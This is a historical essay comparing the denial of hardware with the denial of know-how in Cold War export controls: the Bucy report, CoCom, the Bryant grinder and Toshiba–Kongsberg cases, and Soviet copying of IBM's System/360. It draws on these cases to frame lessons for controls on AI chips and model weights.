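# Denying know-how or denying hardware to rival technology programs: the historical evidence and what it implies for AI

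## What is the difference between denying hardware and denying know-how?

Technology denial is an attempt by one or more states to keep a rival from acquiring a technology, or to delay it. The main legal instrument is the export control, in which a government publishes a list of items that exporters need a licence to send abroad. Since the late 1940s Western governments have applied such controls to computers, nuclear equipment, missiles and encryption software, and since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

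Denying hardware means withholding materials, components, production machines or finished products. Denying know-how means withholding designs, documents, software, training, expert help or research results. Know-how is the practical knowledge needed to design, make, run and repair a technology, whether it is in a file or in an engineer's head.

Hardware is generally easier to control than know-how, because customs officers can inspect shipments and a machine in one factory is not available to another, whereas a drawing can be copied and used in many places at once. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviews controls during and after the Cold War. It concludes that governments can feasibly restrict hardware when its raw materials or subcomponents come from few sources, but that attempts to deny a technology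 that consists almost entirely of software will probably fail. Even a perfectly enforced control may have little effect, however, if the rival can do without the item.

### Five things a state can withhold

The US Commerce Control List has ten categories, such as electronics or marine equipment. It is administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. Each category contains the same five groups: equipment and components; test, inspection and production equipment; materials; software; and technology. In the electronics category, a code that begins with 3A denotes a component, 3B a machine for making or testing components, and 3E the knowledge behind them. For historical comparison, it helps to adapt these groups by merging software with written technology and treating people as a separate class.

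| What a state can withhold | Form of denial | Example from chip-making |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Hardware | Silicon wafers |
| Production machines | Hardware | A machine that prints circuit patterns on wafers |
| Finished products | Hardware | A processor ready for use |
| Documents or code | Know-how | Circuit designs and process recipes |
| People who can teach | Know-how | An engineer who installs and tunes the machine |

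The buyer of a finished product can use it until it wears out, but the buyer of a production machine can keep making more units if the rest of the production line is in place. Some production or test machines matter more because they complete a process line and have no ready substitute. These are called keystone equipment, a term from the 1976 Bucy report to the Pentagon.

Hardware also reveals know-how through reverse engineering, the practice of examining a product to work out how it is designed or made. The legal definition of "technology" allows for this. *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA (the Pentagon office that reviews technology exports), covers the information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item, in any form, including blueprints, manuals, conversation and what a visitor can learn by looking.

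People are harder to list than goods, and US law deals with them partly by regulating what they do. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a section of the eCFR (the official online text of federal regulations), an American may need a licence to service chip-making equipment at a plant in China that makes advanced chips, even if US export law doesn't cover the equipment. The restriction exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a Chinese firm holds a majority stake, and it doesn't cover published information or the results of fundamental research.

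Governments usually deny hardware and know-how together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, certain chip-making items and American support for chip production in a single rule. If the target then falls behind, we can't tell from the rule's date which restriction was responsible.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

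Codified knowledge is what someone can write down and a competent reader can use, such as drawings or code. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from practitioners and that documents do not fully capture. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell." In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The historian Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that builders elsewhere still often failed unless one of Lawrence's students helped them. Even Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington.

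What counts as tacit knowledge changes over time, in large part because of machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying stretches of DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a single technician with "golden hands" to make the reaction work. Later the procedure became standard and manufacturers built it into a machine, so a newcomer now needs only training on that machine. Withholding PCR machines today would therefore deny a rival much of the skill as well as the hardware, while withholding an article on the theory would deny it very little. But even a biologist who has memorised the whole procedure must do it by hand without a machine, and cannot do it at all without the chemical ingredients.

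A machine may not contain all the skill needed to make its product. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested a well-known claim that a home bread-maker and its manual had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. They made bread with and without the machine and compared the actions involved. They concluded that the machine reproduces the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions, and that other people supply the rest. Similarly, a production machine sent abroad replaces some skills but depends on others that its makers may never have thought to mention.

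Dennis gives a clearer example from within a single country. In 1952 the United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave its designers access to all the written knowledge of the first, at Los Alamos. Their first two test devices failed, one with an explosion too weak to destroy the tower that held it. This is good evidence that documents alone don't teach people how to design weapons, but the Livermore group had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, which may have contributed to the failures.

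### Absorptive capacity

Whether machines or documents help a recipient depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to put acquired technology to use, given its people, suppliers and organisation. The term comes from a study of companies. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. The argument drew partly on psychology, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, in part because they better understood what the programming concepts meant.

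They added that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' talents, because knowledge has to pass between departments, and that a firm that fails to invest early in a field may be shut out of it later. Applying this to states takes some care, since ministries don't go bankrupt as firms do, but two consequences for denial seem fairly safe.

Denying hardware can also deny know-how. Cohen and Levinthal report that firms learn to recognise and use new information partly through their own manufacturing, so engineers who never get the machines miss that practice. But denying hardware can also build a rival's know-how, because firms that do their own research are better at using other people's, and a rival cut off from imports has a strong reason to do its own. Gallagher and colleagues found that controls on weapons-related technology had spurred home-grown development. Which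 effect is larger will differ from case to case, and probably depends on how much the rival knew at the start.

### The supplier groups

One country's refusal to sell achieves little if another country will, so supplier states have formed groups to coordinate their export control lists. CoCom, the Western committee for controls against the Soviet bloc, operated from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that CoCom had 17 members and was not based on a treaty, and that only the United States controlled the re-export of goods already shipped to a third country.

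Exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test. The group sets common guidelines for exports of nuclear goods and of ordinary industrial items that a weapons program could use.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement to restrict exports of missiles and the means of making them. Seven states founded it in 1987, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 members in February 2023. Members share a list of controlled exports that includes equipment, software and technology, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, according to the MTCR's *Export Controls*.

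### Chips, algorithms and weights

In AI, chips are hardware and training algorithms are know-how, but model weights have features of both. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running a modern AI model. A training algorithm is the procedure a computer uses to adjust a model, example after example, until its outputs improve. Analysts also multiply chips and algorithms together in a measure called effective compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file can copy it like a document, but can also use it at once like a finished product, without knowing how to train a model and with only enough chips to run it.

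### What would count as success

A denial policy can hurt a rival in four ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- **Delay:** the rival reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would have.
- **Added cost:** it arrives on time but spends more money, materials or skilled labour.
- **Lower quality:** what it builds is less accurate, less reliable or harder to produce in quantity.
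- **A permanent ceiling:** it never reaches the level in question, however long it tries.

A rival can trade the first three against each other. A government in a hurry can pay smugglers' prices, run several approaches in parallel or accept a cruder product, so an observer who looks only at the date of the first success will conclude that the controls did nothing. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" because he expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait, but seldom a halt. Gallagher and colleagues similarly find that denial since the Cold War has slowed determined programs but rarely stopped them. Ceilings are also hard to prove, because a program that gave up after fifteen years might have succeeded after twenty.

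Delay is close to lead time, the number of years by which one country is ahead of another in a technology, but the two are not equal. Suppose the leading country builds a device in 1970 and its rival builds one in 1979. The lead time is nine years. If the rival would have managed it in 1976 with free access to foreign goods and advice, the controls account for three of those years and the other six have some different explanation. In general:

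*delay due to controls = actual date − date without controls*

Nobody can observe when a program would have reached its goal without controls, so it is hard to tell how much they delayed it. A program may be slow because foreigners refused to sell to it, because it was badly run, or because there was little demand for the product at home, and these causes look alike from outside.

In Soviet computing, the effects of export controls are hard to separate from those of domestic waste. Drawing on Soviet archives, Galeev and Sastry describe ministries and intelligence services that bid against each other for the same Western machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all compete for the same IBM computer. A machine that got past CoCom's controls might then go to whoever had the best connections. The controls did not cause most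 of this waste, but they may have added a little to it, because agencies fight harder over things that are scarce.

Historians cannot rerun a program under different conditions, but they can find better evidence of what held it back than its dates alone. A missing item was probably the bottleneck if the program sped up once the item arrived, and probably wasn't if nothing changed. Internal complaints help when they name a particular part or skill. Historians can also compare branches of industry within one country that depended on restricted imports with branches that did not.

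### A grid for comparing cases

The cases, from Soviet mainframes to cryptography, differ in almost every way, but the same two questions apply to each. Did the rival obtain the hardware from outside, and did it obtain the know-how?

| | **Hardware obtained** | **Hardware not obtained** |
|---|---|---|
| **Know-how obtained** | Both | Know-how only |
| **Know-how not obtained** | Hardware only | Neither |

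The most informative cases are those in which a rival had only hardware or only know-how. If a rival with only hardware struggled, its difficulties give some idea of how much the missing know-how mattered. The difficulties of a rival with only know-how similarly give some idea of how much machines and materials mattered. If a rival had both and was still slow, the cause may have been poor absorptive capacity or weak demand. Cases in which a rival had neither show roughly how fast a country can advance alone.

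Real programs don't fit the cells perfectly. A buyer may get the finished product but not the machine that makes it, or the drawings but not a person who can explain them, so an entry under "hardware" or "know-how" has to specify which of the five things the buyer received. A program can also change cells over time. A country that starts with only documents and finds a supplier of machines ten years later belongs in two cells, with a date for each.

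## Why did American planners rank know-how above finished products?

During the détente of the early 1970s, as trade with the Soviet Union grew, the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, which American technologies most needed protection. The board's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force that wrote it.

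The task force wanted the government to guard design and manufacturing know-how closely and to stop controlling most finished products. Learning to make a product also lets a country improve it, which buying the product rarely does. A government can sometimes stop a shipment of machines partway through, but it can't take back know-how that an exporter has already passed on. The task force also believed that a buyer could rarely learn how a product was made by taking it apart.

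This wasn't advice to control knowledge alone. The Defense Science Board asked for tight control of three kinds of export:

- collections of design and manufacturing information that come with detailed instruction;
- keystone equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing;
- products that come with extensive information on operating, applying or maintaining them.

The task force wanted to control keystone equipment, which is hardware, even when the seller taught the buyer very little. It also wanted to keep products of direct military significance on the list.

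### Where four industries keep their know-how

Four subcommittees each studied one industry: airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments or solid-state devices (mainly transistors and chips). They compared American, European and East Asian firms, assessed what Communist countries could already make, and listed the ways technology passed from the firms to those countries.

The four subcommittees found the critical knowledge in different places. The jet engine group placed it in design and development, because the basic science was already public, and the semiconductor group placed it in manufacturing. The airframe and instrument groups thought it lay in the experience of whole organisations, which they called "corporate memory." But all four agreed that the essence of each technology was the detail of how to do things. The Defense Science Board described this detail as hard to earn and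 unlikely to leak by accident, but possible to teach.

This view is close to the idea of tacit knowledge, but the task force was more confident that know-how could be taught. It believed that a full package of information and instruction could transfer nearly all of current American practice fairly quickly. The recipient would need a clear goal, money to pursue it, competent people working directly on the project, and an industrial base that could supply parts and instruments, a combination later called absorptive capacity. The task force thought that Russia and Eastern Europe met these conditions.

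### Seventeen ways to transfer technology

The task force ranked 17 common dealings between companies by how effectively they transferred technology. From most to least effective, the Defense Science Board listed:

1. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run
2. Licences with extensive teaching
3. Joint ventures
4. Technical exchanges with continuing contact
5. Training in high-technology areas
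6. Processing equipment with know-how
7. Engineering documents and technical data
8. Consulting
9. Licences with know-how
10. Documented proposals
11. Processing equipment without know-how
12. Commercial visits
13. Licences without know-how
14. Products sold without maintenance and operating data
15. Undocumented proposals
16. Commercial literature
17. Trade exhibits

The task force ranked the ways of transferring technology by how actively the supplier takes part. In an active relationship, the recipient asks a question, applies the answer, runs into a new problem and asks again, usually for several years. At a trade exhibit, nobody answers follow-up questions. The task force recommended tight control of the most active methods and decontrol of the least active.

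The task force listed licences and processing equipment more than once, ranking them lower when they came with less know-how. A licence ranks second with extensive teaching, ninth with some know-how and thirteenth with none, since a bare patent licence gives only the legal right to make or sell something. Processing equipment drops from sixth to eleventh when the seller leaves out the know-how.

That eleventh place is consistent with the demand to control keystone machines, because the ranking measures how much technology passes to the recipient, and a machine can raise output without passing on the knowledge needed to design the product. The Defense Science Board argued that a particular machine might be the only way for a country with a developed technology base to make a product quickly in quantity. Such a machine was most critical when every other machine on the production line was general-purpose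 and easy to buy. The task force noted that computer-controlled production and test equipment was often the keystone, because it was fast and precise and the user could switch it from one product to another.

### What a buyer can learn from a product

The argument for decontrolling products rests largely on the four subcommittees' finding that reverse engineering was rarely an effective way to discover *current* design and manufacturing methods. If so, a licensing officer only needs to consider what the buyer could do with the product itself. The Defense Science Board conceded that products and brochures help a little, because they show a follower which approaches work, so it doesn't have to pursue the others.

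A licensing case from a few years later fits the claim. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by Congress's auditors, describes an American company that wanted to sell the Soviet Union technical data on advanced metal coatings. Pentagon officials feared that the coatings would end up in military jet engines. At a meeting with the company, they heard that the Soviets already had the most sensitive compound but did not know how to formulate the mixture, and would refuse the package without that information. Having the compound had apparently not been enough for them to work out the formulation.

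The same case shows why the task force worried about irreversibility. The government issued the licences in mid-1978 and suspended them in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then, GAO found, the company had sent all the technical data and given part of the training, but most of the related production equipment was still in the United States. The government could still stop that equipment from leaving, but it could not take back the data.

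There are also clear cases of successful copying. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a CIA paper on Soviet acquisition of Western technology. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union built its Tu-4 after the Second World War by copying an entire American bomber, and later built minicomputers directly copied from Western models. The CIA also noted that the shoulder-fired SA-7 missile shared many features with the American Redeye. These examples don't quite contradict the task force, which was talking about current methods of manufacture, because a country can copy a design and still make the product by older or more expensive methods.

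How well copying works probably depends on the product. *Balancing the National Interest*, a National Academies report from the 1980s, describes reverse engineering as generally unproductive for many items, such as densely packed semiconductor devices. An aircraft's parts can at least be measured and weighed, but a finished chip shows little of the sequence of heating, etching and chemical steps that made it.

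### The case for releasing most products

The task force thought licensing officers were spending their time on the wrong exports. The Office of Export Control, which handled licence requests at the Commerce Department, received more than 200 a day, including 20 to 25 for Communist countries. It gave a routine product sale much the same scrutiny as a deal to teach a manufacturing process. The Defense Science Board proposed quick approval for most commercial products, accepted that some unwanted technology would get through, and suggested that officials might aim to answer 90 per cent of all requests within ten days.

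The task force also wanted officials to stop relying on buyers' promises. Exporters often obtained a licence by submitting a statement that the end use was civilian or by agreeing to inspections. The task force considered such promises worthless for know-how and unreliable for production machines, which can make military parts as easily as civilian ones. Sellers were also expected to report violations by their own customers, although they had an obvious reason not to.

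GAO describes how this worked at the Kama River truck plant, a huge Soviet project that bought much of its equipment in the West. In 1975 the Commerce Department licensed a large American computer for the plant's foundry, with conditions meant to prevent its use in weapons research. The supplier refused to let its employees keep records for the US government of how the computer was used, because the Soviet authorities might accuse them of spying. The US government settled for monthly reports from a representative of the plant, countersigned by the supplier.

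The task force's discussion of computers complicates its case for decontrol. It observed that large installations, whatever their purpose, train programmers and technicians who can later move to military work. Using a finished product can therefore build know-how, even if the product reveals little about how to make another one.

### Small improvements and large jumps

The task force did not recommend denying all know-how forever. It distinguished evolutionary advances from revolutionary ones. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that engineers make in the normal course of work, at a rate that depends more on experience than on elapsed time. Revolutionary advances come from a new concept and raise a technology to a level that a country might not reach by small steps even after many years.

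When both countries are improving the same basic technology, the gap between them tends to narrow even with controls in place. The leader has to find each improvement for itself, while the follower can combine its own work with what spreads from abroad. The Defense Science Board therefore treated controls on evolutionary advances as a way to gain time. It said officials should compare what the recipient would gain immediately with what it would soon achieve anyway, and release the technology once the difference was small.

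Suppose a Soviet factory would take six years to match current American practice without help. Selling it a method that its engineers would have worked out in a year saves them one year, and a government might reasonably allow that. Selling it the current American method saves them six years, and the task force warned about this kind of sale because many small improvements, handed over all at once, can have much the same effect as a revolutionary advance.

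The task force called for outright denial of every key element of revolutionary advances. It thought these advances were also easier to protect, because few people know the method at first and the company that has it recognises its value. A rival may need experience in an unfamiliar field before it can use what it obtains. The Defense Science Board concluded that controls work best on fast-changing technologies and need to accompany vigorous research at home.

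The test depends on the recipient, since a process that is routine in one country can be a revolutionary advance for another. This makes it hard to apply, because officials have to estimate how fast a secretive rival would progress without the export. The task force's answer was to ask people working in the industry, together with the intelligence agencies.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

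Those people had already done most of the work on the report. Six of the 15 listed members of the task force came from companies, including McDonnell Douglas and General Electric, and the rest worked for the government, mostly in the Pentagon. About three-quarters of the members of the four subcommittees were company staff. Boeing, Lockheed, Hewlett-Packard and Motorola were among the firms represented, and Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state group.

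Many of these firms exported the products that they advised the government to decontrol. They also had reason to want know-how kept at home, since the Defense Science Board found that in most of the industries, some companies had sold methods to the Soviet bloc that their competitors regarded as secret. But some of the same firms would have lost business under strict control of factories, licences and joint ventures. These interests are a reason for caution about the firms' advice on products, but they do not show that the executives were wrong about how technology moves.

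A more serious limitation is that the ranking rests on the four groups' experience of dealing with foreign buyers, rather than on a count of past transfers and what the recipients went on to build. The task force called the ranking "obviously arbitrary" and warned readers against treating it as a precise measurement. It was impressed that the groups agreed so closely, but people with similar careers may share the same mistakes.

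Later research has challenged the assumption that the Soviet Union could easily absorb what it was taught. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with current controls on China, argues that Soviet industry had reasonable access to advanced Western technology but struggled to spread it and use it commercially. It cites Philip Hanson's research on the Soviet chemical industry, where imported plants led to continued dependence on imports. Soviet managers once made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. The military sector did better because it had priority for equipment and engineers.

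Estimates of the resulting gap also differ. Using Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained in 1981, the Pentagon calculated that acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The National Academies panel, which also drew on those documents, put the Soviet lag at about 5 to 10 years for most technology with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that it was shrinking. The panel judged a much wider range of goods, so both estimates could be right.

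### From the report to the Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Pentagon adopted the approach quickly. Defense Secretary Harold Brown issued an interim policy on technology exports in August 1977. Congress then passed the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ordered the Pentagon to compile a Militarily Critical Technologies List and base its export control procedures on it. The list covered about fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, software, sensors and underwater systems.

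The task force had hoped for fewer and better-aimed controls, but the new approach made them broader. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes this partly to the focus on know-how. Officials can often distinguish a military product from a civilian one, but the knowledge behind the two overlaps. An air-defence computer and a bank's computer can be listed as separate products, but a list of technologies may cover the methods for making both computers' chips under one entry.

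The way the Pentagon was to compile the list probably added to this. Bucy's group had studied only four industries and recommended that expert panels identify the critical elements of other technologies. A specialist asked to find critical technologies in his own field is likely to find some. Removing an item was harder than adding one, because members of Congress publicised exports that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, and no official wanted to have approved the next one. After the invasion of Afghanistan, in which Soviet units used trucks from the Kama River plant, Washington pressed its CoCom partners for tighter limits on personal computers. The Pentagon insisted on keeping such controls in the 1980s even though, as *The Economist* remarked at the time, the computers were on sale almost everywhere.

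A list of know-how also takes a lot of work to apply. Officials can compare a machine with a performance limit, but they need an expert to judge whether a training contract would convey a critical process. In *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a study for the Pentagon from about 1981, Van Atta, Cauley and Gandle described a licensing system that sent every case through one overloaded deputy director. He chose which of the armed services would review each application, so a service with relevant expertise might never see it. The new law had also imposed deadlines, and the consultants did not expect the Pentagon to hire more staff. They proposed several ways to divide the work, but most of these added reviewers or meetings, although the Bucy report had called for a faster process.

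By the later 1980s, the National Academies panel thought American controls were in danger of "overcorrecting." It supported controls in principle, but found signs that most of the benefit came from a fairly narrow range of goods. These included hardware such as advanced machines for making dense semiconductors, automated equipment for working special metals and composites, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments. The panel reported a common view in the United States that controls should concentrate on manufacturing equipment and related know-how. It also thought that even a few keystone machines could give the Soviet Union "substantial leverage."

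### The Bryant grinding machines

The best-known example of such leverage is the American firm Bryant Grinder's 1972 sale of ball-bearing grinders to the Soviet Union. Ballistic missiles steer using gyroscopes and accelerometers, which sense rotation and acceleration and whose quality depends heavily on small, precise bearings. In the 1950s and 1960s the Soviet bearing industry lagged well behind the West's. Critics of détente later blamed the grinders for a marked improvement in Soviet missile accuracy.

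The sale was legal. GAO does not name the company, but its account of a bearing-machine case matches the dates and the product. The Commerce Department had revoked similar licences in 1961. In 1972, shortly before President Nixon travelled to Moscow, an interagency committee unanimously recommended another refusal, though its members knew that foreign firms offered comparable machines and that an attempt to bring those machines under CoCom control had failed. After Nixon returned, the government reconsidered, and the Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them comparable. The Pentagon withdrew its objection without asking whether Switzerland could be persuaded not to sell, and the committee reversed its recommendation.

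Officials knew that the machines would probably relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. The number of machines the Soviet Union bought is less certain. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, identifies the model as the Centalign-B and puts the number at 164. That figure is plausible but does not come from an official account.

The CIA gave the most useful assessment of the grinders, in the paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. Although the agency was arguing for tighter controls, it said only that the grinders let the Soviet Union make precision bearings in large volume sooner than it probably could have by itself. It added that similar but slower machines were available from several other countries, and that just a few machines of either kind would have met all the needs of Soviet missile designers. Soviet-made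 grinders could probably have produced bearings of the required quality too, but over a long period and with an unusually high proportion of rejects.

By this account, the sale of the grinders saved time and reduced waste, but refusing it would not have capped Soviet missile accuracy. The grinders were not keystone equipment in the strict sense, since the Soviet Union had both foreign and domestic substitutes. An American refusal might have caused only a short delay if Switzerland had supplied even a handful of machines, and a longer one if every supplier had refused. The CIA did not estimate either delay. The CIA also believed that Western guidance technology more generally had almost certainly helped to improve the missiles' accuracy.

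The case still supports part of the Bucy report. Because Soviet missile designers already knew how to use better bearings and had the factories to do it, a machine could help them without much teaching.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg milling machines

The second case broke CoCom's rules. In 1987 American investigators established that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and computer control lets it follow complicated curves accurately. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the machines reached a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. The quieter propellers were valuable because NATO tracked submarines largely by listening for them.

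Its size is harder to establish. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the submarines in one passage as harder for NATO to track and in another as untrackable. A submarine's noise also comes from machinery inside the hull, not just from its propellers. By 1982, the CIA paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted already listed foreign machine tools for cutting large ship-propulsion gears among Soviet acquisitions. Better gears may have made some submarines quieter before anyone in the West noticed the new propellers, although the CIA did not make that connection.

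Engineers who have a milling machine also need to know what shape of propeller is quiet. Soviet engineers must have worked out the design themselves or obtained it elsewhere, perhaps by espionage. The Soviet bloc did collect secrets about submarine warfare. Before his arrest in 1981, the American radar engineer William Bell sold classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer, including one on a sonar array that ships tow behind them to detect submarines. That report could have helped Soviet designers understand how the US Navy listened for submarines, but it is not evidence that spies supplied the propeller design.

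The Soviet Union may not have needed Toshiba for the machines either. Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, also in breach of CoCom's rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that when the French sales came to light, France replied that its machines were only slightly above the permitted limits and that CoCom had not worked very well anyway. If the French machines could have cut the same propellers, the shipyard would still have had a supplier even if Japan and Norway had obeyed the rules.

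## What did the Soviet Union gain by copying IBM's mainframes?

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and five of its allies began building a family of computers modelled on IBM's System/360, the most successful American line of mainframes (large central computers for business and government). Its official name was the Unified System (ES, from the Russian initials), but most people called it Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series." The CIA followed the program for more than a decade, so we know fairly well what the six countries had and lacked.

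### Why Soviet planners chose IBM's design

According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), the Soviet Union built the first electronic computer in continental Europe that stored its own programs, the MESM of 1951. But Soviet factories built computers mainly for scientific and engineering calculations, while American companies found a much larger market in data processing. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) put Soviet output in 1972 at about 1,300 digital computers, against more than 20,000 in the United States. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet machine for data processing, ran for an average of only 20 hours before failing.

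Soviet computers were incompatible with each other, so an enterprise that outgrew its machine had to rewrite its programs for the next one. Customers repaired and modified their own machines, so even two of the same model might not run the same program. Planners wanted an upward-compatible family, in which any program that runs on a small model also runs on the larger ones. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing. Goodman doubts that the Soviet Union ever made more than 1,000 of them. IBM launched the System/360 at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

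The Soviets expected copying IBM's 360 to save time and money. It would also give them access to software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars, and let them fill gaps in their own production with imported IBM equipment. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) argues that they valued the design's low risk even more than the software, since it had already succeeded at IBM and at other Western firms that had adapted it. Some Soviet specialists thought copying was degrading, but the East Germans, who were already adapting IBM's design on their own, argued for it.

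The date of the decision is uncertain. Soviet planners recognised the need for better general-purpose computers early in the 1966–70 five-year plan, and in late 1967 the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn indicated to American businessmen that the government had decided to build a new computer family. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan to copy IBM about ten years earlier. The official history dated the decision to December 1969, when the six governments signed a cooperation agreement. Most of this evidence fits a Soviet commitment in 1966 or 1967 that the agreement later extended to the allies.

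### What the Soviet bloc obtained

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of IBM 360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, and that East Germany secretly acquired an IBM computer or its major components at about the same time. Western governments also allowed some 360s to go to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them.

Documents and code were easier to get than hardware. IBM had thousands of installations around the world, and legal buyers in Eastern Europe received the software and could join SHARE, the group in which IBM users exchanged programs. Goodman concluded that there was no effective way to withhold the software, and that a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. In 1980, the CIA judged that IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, had helped the developers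 of Ryad more than studying IBM hardware had.

Contact with experienced people was scarcer, partly because the Soviet government restricted its citizens' travel. Goodman thought these restrictions had kept Soviet specialists from picking up a good deal of technology. Détente made personal contact easier in the 1970s, but only for a fraction of the Soviet computing community.

The six countries divided the work, although several had joined reluctantly. Poland, for example, already had a line of computers based on British designs. The table shows four of the main models, with the speeds their designers specified and the speeds the CIA reported in 1977.

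| Model | Builders | Nearest IBM 360 | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | None (licensed French design) | 10 | 5–7 |
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union, Bulgaria | Model 30 | 20 | 15–17 |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union, Poland | Model 40 | 100 | 60–70 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | Model 50 | 380 | 250–300 |

All four typically had a quarter of the planned memory. Czechoslovakia built its own modified machine, which found little acceptance even at home. The Soviet Union kept the two largest models, the ES-1050 and ES-1060, for itself. Poland also specialised in printers, Bulgaria in disc drives and Hungary in graphics equipment.

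The Soviet teams copied IBM's architecture, which is the set of instructions a program can use and the way the main parts work together, but designed their own circuits for it. The East Germans also tried to copy the components, by taking IBM equipment apart and measuring it. Their effort took at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work. The East German ES-1040 later ran an unmodified IBM operating system, whereas Hungarian users could not get an IBM program to run on the Soviet ES-1020. But the East German success may owe more to good engineering than to exact copying. When American analysts examined an ES-1040 circuit board, they found excellent workmanship and no sign that it had been copied from a Western board.

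*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's 360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication," because nobody had copied a major computer system down to interchangeable circuit parts. His reasoning is close to the Bucy report's view that products seldom reveal current manufacturing methods.

### From prototype to mass production

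In August 1973 the CIA judged that Ryad was at least three years late. The Soviet government had never published a production target, so the analysts inferred one from officials' remarks and training plans. A deputy chairman of the State Planning Commission had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 new computers in 1971–75, and the government planned to train enough specialists to run about 15,000 Ryads. The analysts concluded that Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but they expected it to make a few hundred.

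Soviet industry did not have the parts for more. The CIA compared the needs of 3,000 small Ryads a year with the country's entire output in 1972:

| Part | Needed for 3,000 small Ryads | Soviet output in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits (chips) | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Magnetic-core memory | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disc units | 10,000 | Negligible |

Ryad also had to share the good chips with weapons makers and other computer programs. Assembling the processors alone would have taken about 2 million square feet, four times the size of the largest Soviet computer plant, in Minsk, which was still busy making the Minsk-32.

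The CIA thought that secretly acquired 360s and their documentation had probably shortened the work on a Soviet prototype, but that inspecting hardware did not make it easier to move from the laboratory to mass production. The history of the ES-1020 supports this view. Soviet engineers built a prototype in 1970, it passed acceptance tests in 1971, and the first customers reportedly received machines in early 1972. Within two months the machines were back at the Minsk plant for redesign, and a small number of users were still testing the model in mid-1973.

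The chips illustrate the limits of copying in more detail. The smaller Ryads used a Soviet version of Texas Instruments' 7400 series, a family of logic chips, and the CIA found that the early Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. But transistors in these circuits can saturate, which makes them slow to switch off. American manufacturers prevented this by adding gold to a precise part of the chip. Soviet engineers instead added an extra transistor to the circuit, probably because their factories could not control the gold process precisely enough. Ryad's chips also ran at different speeds from IBM's circuits, so IBM's microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside the processor, was practically useless to the Soviet teams, and they had to write their own.

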